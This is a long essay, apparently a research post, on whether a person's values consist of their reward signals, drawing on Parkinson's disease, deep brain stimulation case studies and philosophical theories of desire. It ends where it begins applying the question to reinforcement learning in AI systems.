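Ms. A said she felt as if someone had programmed her to gamble. In Healthtalk's *Embarrassing symptoms of Parkinson's disease*, a patient named Helen said that without help she would have become "more of this person that wasn't me."

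Other patients accept the change. Tayim, Panicker and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*, interviewed nine people whose sexual urges had increased sharply after they developed Parkinson's disease. All nine mainly blamed their medication, but six said their sexuality fit their own values. One woman wished she had had more sex earlier in her life. Another participant felt ashamed because she had been taught growing up that masturbation was dirty.

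Knowing that a drug caused an urge doesn't settle whether the urge is one's own. A man may know that he took up sailing because his brother-in-law pressed him to, and still love it. But people may judge an urge differently once it has gone. Helen spoke after her compulsion had gone, while Tayim and colleagues' participants still described themselves as hypersexual, including four who had stopped the drug they blamed. Only nine of the 33 patients who had reported the problem took part in that study, and those who felt more ashamed may have been less willing to. Asking the same patients before, during and after treatment would show whether their endorsement comes and goes with the urge.

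Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a broken television, but for two years Ms. A had no reason to suspect a fault, because her neurologist had ruled out the drug as the cause. She still judged her gambling to be wrong. Her long-held concern for her family and for paying her debts survived as a judgment, although it no longer controlled what she did. A defender of the ground-truth claim can point out that gambling also brought her debts and quarrels, which are strong negative reward signals. The defender then has to explain why those signals should matter more than the euphoria in determining what she valued, even though the euphoria had more influence on how she spent her evenings.

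### Apathy after surgery for Parkinson's disease

The subthalamic nucleus is a small structure deep in the brain that helps restrain action. Stimulating it improves movement so much that doctors can usually reduce a patient's dopamine medication. Compulsions then tend to ease. Six of the nine Swedish patients who reported having had the surgery said it improved their impulse control disorder, and none said it made the disorder worse.

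Many patients lose motivation instead. Stéphane Thobois and colleagues sharply reduced 63 patients' dopamine medication after surgery. According to *The effect of deep brain stimulation on the non-motor symptoms of Parkinson's*, 34 of them became apathetic, after about five months on average. About half recovered within the year. Patients were at higher risk if their mood and anxiety had swung with each dose before the operation. Brain scans suggested the apathetic patients had lost more of the dopamine supply to regions involved in motivation.

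Thobois's group later tested whether piribedil, a dopamine agonist, would restore motivation in 37 patients with apathy after surgery. The patients took either piribedil or a placebo for 12 weeks. Apathy scores fell by about 35 percent on piribedil and 3 percent on the placebo. KD had similarly recovered his drive on dopamine drugs after his strokes. Such quick recoveries suggest that the patients had kept their values and lost only the drive to act on them, though the trial did not measure what they cared about.

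The delay is puzzling because the drugs leave the body within days, but the apathy took months to appear. Patients may have kept acting on stored estimates of each activity's value until enough disappointing experiences lowered those estimates. Slow adaptation of dopamine receptors could also explain the delay. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask patients which activities they resumed soon after surgery and which they put off. If falling estimates explain the delay, the activities patients resumed first should lose their appeal first.

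Withdrawal of medication probably does not fully explain apathy after deep brain stimulation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Apathy following Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation of Subthalamic Nucleus in Parkinson's Disease*, pooled nine studies and found that apathy scores were worse after surgery by about a third of a standard deviation. *Treatment of Apathy in Parkinson’s Disease and Implications for Underlying Pathophysiology*, a recent review, cites a meta-analysis in which the increase did not depend on how much medication doctors had withdrawn. It also describes a study in which the active electrodes of patients with apathy were more often in parts of the subthalamic nucleus connected to brain areas for thinking than in parts connected to areas for movement. Estimates of how many patients become apathetic range from 21 to 78 percent, according to *A multicenter double-blind randomized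 crossover study*, a trial protocol.

Stimulation also changes how patients decide. Pagnier, Asaad and Frank (2024) gave Parkinson's patients choices that set effort against reward. Dopamine medication made patients give more weight to reward relative to effort. Stimulation instead lowered the amount of evidence they needed before deciding, so they chose quickly but inconsistently. A patient who accepts an offer during stimulation that he would otherwise have declined may simply have stopped deliberating too soon.

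One experiment found an effect on something closer to a value. People like to choose for themselves, even when doing so earns them nothing extra. Bendetowicz, Temiz and colleagues measured this liking separately from the rewards at stake, in *Influence of deep brain stimulation and dopaminergic therapy on intrinsic preference* (2025). Twenty patients with subthalamic electrodes showed a reduced preference for free choice with the current off and a stronger one with it on. Another 25 patients did the task on and off their dopamine medication, and a single dose made no difference. Patients on lower long-term doses did have a weaker preference, but a correlation can't show that the dose was responsible. (The title of what appears to be an earlier version, *deep brain stimulation and dopamine medication enhance free choice preference*, credits the medication as well.)

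Turning the stimulator on moved patients toward the usual human preference for choosing for themselves, and turning it off reversed the change. If freedom of choice is a value, these patients valued it less when the stimulator was off. But a task like this measures a momentary inclination. A patient might let the computer choose for him while the stimulator is off and still object strongly if his son tried to take over his finances.

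### Stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression

Surgeons who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder often place electrodes in the nucleus accumbens or in the fibers just above it, which connect the frontal cortex with deeper structures. In a Dutch trial that Damiaan Denys and colleagues published in 2010, nine of 16 patients improved substantially.

Sanneke de Haan and colleagues later interviewed 18 people who had received this treatment. Many had become more confident and worried less. Some said they were more themselves than before, while others found some of their new behavior unfamiliar. It is hard to know what "more themselves" means for someone who has been ill since childhood and has no healthy adult self to remember. They may be comparing the result with the life they had always wanted, and if so, they are judging the treatment by values they already held.

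Eran Klein and colleagues interviewed people who had received deep brain stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. One participant with depression could no longer clearly separate the effects of the illness, the device and their own character.

In depression, the first effects of stimulation can look like the return of an old interest. Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues reported in 2008 on three severely depressed patients with electrodes in the accumbens. Soon after the current came on, one remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and he visited it the next day. Another wanted to take up bowling again, which she had enjoyed 12 years earlier, before her depression. She wanted this before she had bowled again, so she had not relearned the wish from new pleasure in the game. A stored copy of the old value would explain this well, with the current restoring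 her drive to act on it. But these remarks are suggestive at best, because there were only three patients and their doctors hoped to see such changes. A larger trial, which stimulated a neighboring target, found no significant advantage over sham stimulation after 16 weeks. Three of the 15 patients with the current on improved substantially, as did two of the 14 with it off.

### The man who loved Johnny Cash

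The clearest report of a new preference that depends on electrical stimulation concerns musical taste. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., a Dutchman who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Six months after stimulation began, with behavioral therapy as well, his score on the standard symptom scale had fallen from 33 to 8. He felt calm and assertive, and began to call himself "Mr. B. II."

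Music had never mattered much to Mr. B., and his tastes had stayed the same for decades. He liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and especially the Rolling Stones. About half a year after surgery to implant a brain stimulator, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. He never tired of the songs, and he paced the room as they played, feeling like the hero of a movie. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he stopped listening to Cash without noticing and went back to his old favorites.

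Mantione and colleagues don't think listening to Johnny Cash had become a new compulsion for Mr. B., because he listened for pleasure, felt no anxiety beforehand and was not upset when he couldn't listen. His preference therefore seems to have involved liking as well as wanting. He also fully endorsed it.

The standard learning rule doesn't predict how Mr. B. lost his preference for Cash. After years of enjoying Cash's songs, he should have had a high stored estimate of their value, which would have fallen only gradually as he listened without the current. Instead, he stopped listening to Cash at once. He may have needed the current for the songs to move him, or what he had learned may have been tied to the stimulated state, much as some rats' reluctance to press a lever seemed to be tied to being drugged. His old tastes had survived years of neglect, as stored copies should.

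A more ordinary explanation is that Mr. B.'s taste followed his mood. Mantione and colleagues suggest that Johnny Cash's music suited the confident man he had become, and he may have lost that confidence when the stimulator's battery ran down. In that case, his preference for music that matched his mood stayed constant. He would then resemble the rats that like strong salt only when they lack it.

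Nobody tested Mr. B. with the current on and off while hiding from him which it was, and the report doesn't give the number of times the batteries failed. A simple blind test would be to play him unfamiliar songs by Cash and by the Stones on several days, with the stimulator secretly on or off, and ask him to rate the songs and his mood each time. Even a positive result would concern only his taste in music. Mantione and colleagues do not report any change in his marriage, friendships or sense of right and wrong.

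### Robert Heath's self-stimulation patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in patients' brains in 1950. In 1963 he described two patients who could stimulate several sites in their own brains by pressing buttons. One, a man with narcolepsy, often chose a site in the septal region, near the nucleus accumbens. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it, and his frantic pressing sometimes left him frustrated. The other, a man with epilepsy, most often chose a site in the thalamus that made him irritable. Stimulating it seemed to bring him close to recalling a memory, and he kept pressing to try to retrieve it.

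In 1972 Heath and Charles Moan described a third patient, known as B-19, a depressed 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy. He stimulated his septal region up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the experimenters took the button away. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach point out that Heath never quoted B-19 as saying that the stimulation itself felt wonderful. The stimulation may mainly have made him want to press the button again and want sex.

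The three reports describe some pleasure but much more urge. The second patient is the clearest example, because he pressed most often for a feeling he disliked. A rat that pressed a lever so often would seem to value the stimulation highly, and we know that inference would be wrong for this patient only because he described the feeling.

Heath wanted to make B-19 heterosexual, and arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute after a session of stimulation. B-19 was a troubled young man in a psychiatric unit at a time when doctors treated homosexuality as an illness, so he probably could not freely refuse. Some of Heath's earlier patients had suffered brain infections and seizures. The evidence is also poor, because Heath used no sham stimulation, chose which remarks to report and had a theory to defend. B-19 later said he had had an affair with a woman, but he had also had sex with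 men for money. His case therefore gives no good reason to think that stimulation changed his sexual orientation.

A later case showed more clearly that a person can reject an urge produced by electrical stimulation. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also caused erotic feelings, and she came to use it all day, neglecting her family and hygiene, until she developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device from her, but she soon demanded it back. Her commitment to her family and health had survived alongside the urge, and she acted on whichever was stronger at the moment.

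### How often stimulation changes personality

Walter Glannon, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, warned in *Stimulating brains, altering minds* that deep brain stimulation can change a patient's thought and personality. The best-known evidence comes from a 2006 study in which Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease. After subthalamic surgery, 19 of them said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Of the 16 who had been working before surgery, only nine went back to work, although the operation had improved their movement.

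In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued that philosophers had relied too heavily on reports of personality change after deep brain stimulation. They searched more than 1,500 articles and found many that discussed changes to personality or identity but very few that had measured them. Nobody therefore has a reliable figure for how common these changes are, though the lack of studies doesn't show that they are rare.

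Estimates of personality change also depend on whom researchers ask. When Catharine Lewis and colleagues interviewed patients and their caregivers a year after subthalamic surgery, about 22 percent of the patients had noticed a change in personality or mood, compared with 44 percent of the caregivers. Patients may lack insight into their own behavior. Caregivers may also be reacting to the patient's new independence, such as a husband suddenly wanting to go out alone after ten years of needing help.

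Most studies can't separate the effects of the stimulation current from those of other changes that happen at the same time. Doctors reduce the patient's medication, the disease progresses, and a person who had organized their life around an illness has to find something else to do. The seven patients who did not return to work may have lost their commitment to it, become apathetic, or decided that they would rather spend their healthier years with their grandchildren. Researchers could better isolate the current's effects by comparing patients who have the surgery with patients on a waiting list, asking both groups beforehand which commitments matter most to them, and later testing the operated patients with the current on and off.

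A Dutch case comes closer to such a test. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator relieved his symptoms but made him manic. He ran up large debts, and drugs did not control the mania. With the stimulator off, his judgment returned, but he was bedridden. In that state he decided to have it switched back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. He therefore endorsed the treatment while it was not affecting him, accepting the mania so that he could move. His decision doesn't show that he endorsed the spending, and it may even show the opposite, since he agreed to live where other people could stop him.

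## Theories that define values by reward

Patients and animals that lose part of their reward signaling suggest a short argument against the ground-truth claim:

1. If a person's values are whatever their reward signals encode, anyone who loses the signals loses the values.
2. Some people and animals have lost the signals and kept the values.
3. Therefore, values are not whatever reward signals encode.

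The conclusion follows only if "signals" and "values" keep the same meaning throughout, and both premises turn out to be doubtful.

### Would losing the signals remove the values?

Whether values persist without reward signaling depends on which signals count. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a person's values exist to the extent that one consistent valuation would account for their reward signals, but the definition doesn't specify which period those signals must come from. Suppose a woman who loves gardening loses all reward signaling at 60. If signals from her whole life count, she could still value gardening, because the loss doesn't erase the sixty years of signals that encode that value.

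If only recent signals count, the woman's record is blank after a few years and her values are gone. Wentworth and Lorell need some such limit, because they count the lasting changes in reward that come with aging and pregnancy as changes in values. But a permanent loss of the signal is also a lasting change. Her record could be described as "She loves gardening, but the signal failed at 60" or "She loved gardening until 60 and has loved nothing since." These descriptions are about equally short, so compression barely favors either one. A brain scan that showed damage would favor the first. What the woman values would then depend partly on what counts as a fault in a brain, which can't be determined from her reward signals.

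### Has anyone lost the signals and kept the values?

No known case shows values persisting with no reward signal at all. Rats with almost no dopamine still react to sugar with pleasure, and a Parkinson's patient who hates an idle day still gets a negative reward signal. Habib's professor comes closest, since he kept teaching for years without any liking or enthusiasm that he could report, but nobody tested his response to food, money or pain.

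The meaning of "value" also shifts from case to case. The dopamine-deficient mice still made an easy choice, sugar over water. The depressed people kept their ratings of importance, and the professor kept a sense of duty. If any such sign counts as a surviving value, almost nobody ever loses one. If a value is what someone works for unprompted, most of these patients lost values. If it is what someone says is important, many patients kept theirs, but they could have been repeating opinions they formed before the illness.

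The argument therefore fails against the claim that all of a person's reward signals together determine their values. It works better against narrower claims, such as the claim that an animal values only what its current dopamine signals mark as good, because mice with almost no dopamine choose sugar.

### How good is the database reply?

A messaging app's database supplies the entries that the cache copies, and engineers trust the database when the two differ. Reward seems to play the first of these roles for values, as their source. Most of the preferences that survived in patients and animals had formed while reward signaling worked, as the database reply predicts.

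The evidence that reward settles disagreements is much weaker. Ms. A felt euphoric at the slot machines but still judged her gambling wrong. The woman with the thalamic electrode begged her relatives to keep the control away from her. A defender of the theory can attribute both judgments to other rewards, such as family affection, but then the rewards conflict and something else has to decide between them.

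The reply also conflates where values come from with what they are. Children learn grammar from the speech around them, but grammar doesn't consist of that speech, since a sailor who has been alone on an island for thirty years still has it. Values could likewise come from reward without consisting of it. The database reply is a good defense of the claim that reward is the normal origin of values, but it doesn't establish the ground-truth claim, which is about what values are.

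To show that stored values had become the source of what a person values, and were no longer just a record of past rewards, the person would have to use them to overrule a working reward signal. Suppose a man with blunted rewards can choose between two settings on a stimulator. One restores his old enjoyment of woodworking and of his grandchildren. The other makes him enjoy slot machines more than he has ever enjoyed anything. If he chooses the first, he may only be using values learned from past rewards to restore the reward signal that taught them. But if he then spends a month on each setting, and still asks to go back to the first while the second is giving him intense pleasure, he has used his stored values to overrule his current rewards.

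Any pleasures the man chose not to restore would also be evidence. If he used to enjoy smoking but disapproved of it, he might ask for all his old pleasures back except that one. He would then be editing the record, whereas an engineer who refills a database from a cache copies everything. The defender could trace the man's disapproval to other rewards, but would need to identify them, since otherwise no choice he made could count against the claim.

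The nearest real case is the Dutch patient whose stimulator made him manic. While it was off, he decided to have it switched on again and to live in a hospital. He used the values he held with the stimulator off to choose the future state of his reward system. But he still had some working reward signals at the time, so his decision did not depend on stored values alone.

A reader of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* suggests how stored values might take over from reward during normal development. On this account, a young brain learns to recognize a class of valuable things, such as knowledge, love and freedom. It also learns which changes in values are acceptable, such as a new interest in sex at puberty, and which are not, such as a heroin addiction. Reward helps to build this recognizer, which can later use reward as evidence or ignore it. If this is right, losing reward signals in infancy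 would do more harm than losing them at 50. The database reply predicts the same, so evidence from early brain damage can't distinguish between the two.

### Byrnes on false signals

Wentworth and Lorell must explain what makes a drug rush a false signal before they can set it aside. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, objected in the comments on their essay that whether a person calls the rush false itself depends on what that person finds motivating.

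Byrnes observes that a thing can seem good or bad to people, and that the thought of themselves pursuing it can separately seem good or bad. A man who finds cigarettes appealing but dislikes the thought of himself as a smoker will describe his craving as an intrusion. If the thought of himself smoking also appeals to him, he will say that he wants to smoke. Similarly, one drug user may say that the drug is awesome, while another says that it is hacking their reward system. In Byrnes's view, the second user has not necessarily detected a fault, and may just dislike the thought of themselves pursuing the drug, perhaps because of what other people would think. The difference affects behavior, because only the first user will make plans to get more of the drug.

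Defenders of the reward account replied that this is compatible with their view. They argued that people have a mental model of themselves, so a drug and the pursuit of the drug can bring different rewards, and a person can value each differently. That seems right, but if people reject a signal because another reward makes them dislike pursuing it, their rejection is not an independent check on reward. Two patients could have the same urge from the same drug, and only the one who grew up ashamed of such urges would call it false. In Tayim and colleagues' interviews, most participants accepted their heightened sexuality and one was ashamed because of her upbringing, which suggests that something like this happens.

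Some evidence doesn't depend on how Ms. A felt about being a gambler, though. Her urges began after she started pramipexole and stopped when she gave it up. But this shows only that the drug caused the urges. Dopamine drugs also caused KD to take an interest in life again, and few people would call that a false signal. To say that a drug distorted Ms. A's values and restored KD's, we have to compare the result with something, most obviously what each patient cared about before.

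### Schroeder's reward theory of desire

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder ties desire to reward differently, so someone can desire a thing without enjoying it or trying to get it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) proposes that to desire something is to "use representations of p to drive reward-based learning," where p is the desired state of affairs. Schroeder later developed the theory with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014).

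Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer. His partner moves toward him, he steps back at the right moment, and she smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a learning signal that makes him more likely to step that way again, the smile was a reward, and Juan therefore desired it or something it stood for, such as her approval. A desire in this sense is a lasting arrangement in the brain, like the wiring that lets a switch turn on a bulb, so people still have desires when they are asleep.

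According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder places the representations in this arrangement in the cortex and the hypothalamus. They send signals to dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which send out the learning signal. The same dopamine helps select actions in the striatum and normally causes pleasure. Action and pleasure are thus typical effects of desire, and a person could lose either and keep the desire. Carolyn Morillo had earlier identified dopamine release with pleasure, but that is hard to reconcile with rats that enjoy sugar after losing nearly all their dopamine.

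Arpaly and Schroeder cite Parkinson's disease as evidence that desire depends on the dopamine system, because patients lose motivation as that system fails. Their theory also implies that a patient can lose the motivation to do something and still desire it. Suppose a man with very little dopamine in his putamen sits indoors all day. Under their theory, he still desires to be in the garden if reaching it would trigger a learning signal. Parkinson's disease spares much of the dopamine supply to the nucleus accumbens, so some of that signal probably remains. The theory can therefore explain why many patients say they want to do things they don't do.

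The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more familiar example of the same separation. A parent who is sleepy or in low spirits is less ready to act for a child's benefit, but wants the child to do well just as much as before. This case is a problem for a theory that measures desire by its power over action, but not for Schroeder's.

However, Parkinson's disease also kills neurons that carry the learning signal. If a patient lost that signal completely, Schroeder's theory would imply that he desired nothing, even if he begged to go outside. The dopamine-deficient mice raise a related problem, because they learned to prefer a compartment where they had received morphine, although they had almost no dopamine during training. If learning from reward is what makes something a desire, the mice had desires that did not depend on dopamine. Schroeder could accept this and keep his definition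 if he gave up the claim that all desires work through the dopamine system.

### Objections to Schroeder's theory

The most direct objection to using Parkinson's disease as evidence comes from the review of *In Praise of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Even if people need dopamine to act on any desire, their desires may not all be in the dopamine system. Some could come from judgments about what would be best and depend on dopamine only to produce action. The reviewer thinks self-control supports this possibility because it seems to rely on the prefrontal cortex, and if all desires were of one kind, it would be hard to explain why only some of them can recruit that region.

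The 2004 book's argument also depends on the meaning of "reward." In everyday speech, a reward is something a person earns or deserves, while in psychology it is anything that reinforces behavior. Schroeder reasons that to receive a reward is to receive something one desires. He then argues that because the science of reinforcement explains what rewards are, it also explains what desires are. The book's reviewer points out that this works only if "reward" means the same thing in both steps.

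The reviewer also objects to Schroeder's treatment of hunger, because a hungry child who reaches for a roll surely wants the roll. Schroeder looks for stable desires, and the desire for food comes and goes, so the theory treats food as a means to a lasting, unconscious desire for bodily balance. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay similarly suggested that salt-deprived rats valued balance all along, which faces the same objection. According to the reply, this holds only if one constant value describes the rats' rewards more compactly than two.

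In a review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire*, Behme questions whether a theory of desire has to explain normal and disordered behavior in the same way. Behme has Tourette's syndrome in mind, but the point applies equally to Parkinson's disease. If the explanations can differ, the cases for and against Schroeder's theory would both be weaker, since both rely on evidence from patients.

Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system but disagrees about which state. Pober defines desire by what the system expects to be rewarding, whereas Arpaly and Schroeder define it by what the system would register as a reward when it occurs.

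In Pober's examples, Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs until she tries them and loves them. Homer's mouth waters at a candy bar he remembers from childhood, but he finds it far too sweet when he eats it. If desire depends on the reward received, Marge had wanted frog legs all along, or at least something that tastes like them, and Homer had not wanted the candy bar. Pober thinks it is more natural to say that Homer wanted the candy and that Marge acquired a new desire. Timing supports this, because desires make people seek things and so must be active before those things arrive.

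Arpaly and Schroeder rejected this option, arguing that a prediction can be true or false and a desire can't. Pober replies that a belief that tomorrow will be sunny in Boston and a desire for sun there tomorrow have the same content. The difference is that if the sky is cloudy, the believer should change their mind, and the person with the desire should change the weather if they can.

This dispute matters for the database reply because, if Pober is right, a surviving estimate of reward in the brain's reward system is a desire rather than a copy of one. The two theories also disagree about Ms. A. In Arpaly and Schroeder's account of addiction, drugs inflate the expected reward, which adds a force out of proportion to the desire. They use this to explain why we judge someone who leaves small children in a freezing car to take cocaine a little less harshly than someone who leaves them there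 to watch football. If pramipexole worked in the same way, Ms. A never wanted to gamble as much as her behavior suggested. On Pober's theory, the drug increased the desire itself.

### Desire as a disposition or a belief

Many philosophers define desire without mentioning reward. The most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A person can have this disposition without acting on it, as when asleep or drugged. KD could therefore have wanted to set up his music system even though something kept him from acting. His quick response to L-dopa supports that description. But the drug could also have restored a desire he had lost, and the theory gives no clear way to tell which happened.

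Warren Quinn's counterexample to the motivational theory of desire is Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn radios on but doesn't seem to want them on. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, argues that the theory can survive this case. Some compulsions resemble Radioman's, such as repeatedly pressing a button for a feeling one dislikes.

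According to a second theory, which may go back to Socrates, to desire something is to believe that it is good. In T. M. Scanlon's version, the desires that move people are judgments about what they have reason to do. On this theory, depressed people still desire their goals if they rate them as highly as other people rate theirs. The theory is harder to apply to rats, which seem to want things without having any concept of goodness.

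Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid part of this difficulty by saying that to desire something is for it to appear good to you, much as a stick in water appears bent. People can believe that something is good even when it doesn't appear good to them. This may have been true of Anderson and colleagues' students with more depressive symptoms, because imagining success moved them less but their ratings of importance were not significantly lower. If so, they desired their goals less by Stampe and Oddie's definition but not by Scanlon's.

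### Goals as the source of reward

Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield proposed in 2019 that people's goals determine what is rewarding for them. A parent who wants her children to flourish is rewarded when they do. This reverses the ground-truth claim and would explain how someone can work for years toward something that brings no immediate pleasure. On this view, a patient with weak dopamine signals would keep her goals, and reaching one would still count as a success.

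De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, objects that this leaves the origin of goals unexplained. People seem to acquire goals by learning, but learning needs some standard of success, which is what the goals were supposed to provide. De Font-Reaulx also rejects the view that reward is simply the brain's innate response to things like food and injury, because it implies that love and science are only means to such responses and that the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced them.

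De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity called basic value, which the mind tries to maximize. A reward signal can change a person's estimate of basic value, just as an image on the retina can change an estimate of how far away an object is. In both cases, the estimate is about something other than the evidence for it. Knowledge can also change the estimate of basic value, as when someone who wants a donut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less.

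The ordinary learning rule still works if the signal is right on average. If $u$ is the basic value of an outcome and $o$ is the signal it produces, the condition is

$$E[o] = u$$

Random errors then cancel out and the estimate settles at $u$. If an illness subtracts 4 from every signal, an outcome with a basic value of 10 produces an average signal of 6, and the estimate settles at 6. De Font-Reaulx would call the patient's estimate mistaken, because the outcome is still worth 10. If values consisted of the signals themselves, a lasting change of this kind would make the outcome worth 6.

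But it is hard to say what makes 10 the right number. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that controls motivation in proportion to its size. A person could aim at holiness, for instance, even if nothing in the world is holy. In apathy, however, motivation falls while the patient may still care. A defender of the theory has to treat apathy as a breakdown in that control, and then needs evidence other than motivation to show what the patient's mind was aiming at.

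### Values in the way people divide up a situation

Aronowitz argues that people's values also lie in how they divide up the possibilities when they plan. One example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she eats meat and dairy together, but when she plans lunch she still asks which of the two to have. Someone else might ask whether to have something spicy and end up with a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her former way of life.

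This suggests a way to look for values in apathetic patients without relying on effort or ratings of importance. A clinician could ask a patient to list ways he might spend a free Saturday. If he lists two concerts and a record shop, music still shapes how he sees his options, even if he stays at home. The list could be left over from past rewards, though, and patients with auto-activation deficit may list nothing because no thoughts come to them unprompted.

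Aronowitz also describes how a new value might begin without any reward from the thing valued. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he spends so much time with a brother who does that he picks up the habit of planning with birds in mind. Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about them. A defender of the ground-truth claim could reply that spending time with his brother was rewarding. Also, probably not every such habit is a value. Masha's question about lunch might just be a familiar way to narrow down a menu, and if she never minded the answer, it would be odd to say that she cared.

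Most of these philosophers do not discuss the patients in the table, so the entries are inferences from their theories.

| What a desire or value is | Depressed person who rates a goal highly but expects little pleasure from it | KD before treatment, with regard to music | Ms. A on pramipexole, with regard to gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to act | Still desires it if only pessimism prevents action | Desire blocked or lost | Strong desire |
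| A belief about reasons | Still desires it | Depends on what he believes about music | Little desire, since she thinks it wrong |
| Whatever would register as a reward | Still desires it if success would register | Still desires it if music would register | Desire weaker than the urge |
| Whatever the reward system expects to be rewarding | Weaker desire | Probably weaker desire | Stronger desire than before |
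| An acquired goal | Still a goal | Still a goal if he never gave it up | Conflicts with her older goals |
| An estimate of basic value | Estimate may be too low | Estimate may be intact but unable to motivate him | Estimate probably too high |
| Partly a way of dividing up options | Depends on which options come to mind | Depends on which options come to mind | She also values gambling if she plans her days around it |

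The theories differ most on Ms. A, so patients whose urges conflict with their judgment test the theories better than patients who have only slowed down.

### Judgment without motivation

In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), the philosopher Michael Stocker argued that illness, tiredness or despair can leave people without any desire to do the good they see they could do. If he is right, believing that something is good is not the same as desiring it. It is less clear whether such a person still values the good they see.

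Moral philosophers debate a version of the same question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), internalists think that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation. Externalists think that the motivation depends on a separate desire.

Michael Smith defends internalism, the view that motivation comes with moral judgment, with an example. Jones protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible. We expect her to stop protesting, which internalism easily explains. Smith thinks externalists must attribute the change to a general desire to do whatever is right. He objects that this would make Jones oddly detached, because good people care directly about justice or their families. Externalists answer that she can care about her family and also want to do right. Sigrun Svavarsdottir adds that a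 wish to be moral may lead someone to help a neighbor at first, and that the concern for the neighbor can then continue without that wish.

Smith expects Jones to stop only if she is not depressed, apathetic or weak-willed, so a listless patient does not refute internalism. This exception would make the theory untestable if failing to act on one's judgments were the only sign of apathy, but medicine provides others. Schmidt's patients had visible damage to the basal ganglia, and KD's drive returned with drug treatment. *Understanding disrupted motivation in Parkinson's disease through a value-based decision-making lens* (Le Heron, Morris and Manohar, 2025) also connects apathy to brain systems needed for goal-directed behavior. Internalists therefore have good reason to treat these patients as exceptions.

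The exception for apathy applies less well to people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex is damaged in adulthood, since many of them are active but behave badly. Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational*, argues that such patients have normal moral beliefs but no inclination to act on them, which makes them "walking counterexamples" to internalism. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine objected in 2008 that the evidence does not show what these patients judge about their own situations as they act. A patient may correctly say what someone in a story should do but never conclude that he should do the same when his own savings are at stake. Roskies's argument also requires that the patients have no moral motivation at all, because internalists accept that stronger desires can outweigh moral motivation. Researchers could test both points by asking patients, immediately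 before a real decision, what they ought to do, and then measuring even small efforts to do it.

Neuroscience might also show whether a judgment can create a desire. Schroeder (2016), in *The Causal Map and Moral Psychology*, imagines Farhad, who thinks it best to vote for a strike and raises his hand. Perhaps the judgment alone was enough, or perhaps Farhad already wanted to do whatever was best. Schroeder suggests tracing which brain activity directly triggers the dopamine system. If judgments about what is best typically trigger it, that would support the view that dopamine activity expresses such judgments. If the main triggers are sweet tastes and other bodily comforts, that would support a theory based on pleasure.

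The evidence so far doesn't settle Farhad's case. In *Moral judgment and motivation*, May (2012) accepts for the sake of argument that normal actions depend on the brain's reward center, while tics and some habits bypass it. That would show that a desire comes before the action, but not that it comes before the judgment, because Farhad's belief that he should strike could have produced his desire to raise his hand.

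David Lewis held that to value something is to want to want it, and to want this for its own sake. This definition works well for listless people. A Parkinson's patient who feels no pull toward her garden but wishes she did still values gardening. Ms. A wanted to gamble, but if she also wished she didn't want to, she did not value it. The professor did his duty and complained of nothing, so by this definition he may not have valued his work at all.

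A clinician could apply this test by asking a patient whether he would want his old interest back even if nobody else would notice or benefit. A man who wants to enjoy his job again only so that his wife will stop worrying values her peace of mind, but not necessarily the job. If he wants the interest back for its own sake, then judging the work to be good counts as valuing it, even if he feels no pull toward it. That wish is itself a desire, though, and on Schroeder's theory it depends on a learning signal that would respond if his interest returned.

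## How reward shapes the goals of AI systems

No known patient has lost every reward signal, but an AI developer can remove all of a system's reward by changing a line of code, because the reward is a number that a training program calculates. AI systems could therefore stand in for such a patient if reward plays a similar role in people and AI systems. Researchers disagree about what that role is, even in AI systems.

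### How a reward changes a model

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In reinforcement learning, the model takes an action, the training program scores the result, and the program adjusts the weights so that well-scored actions become more likely. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training methods, use this rule:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad A = R - b$$

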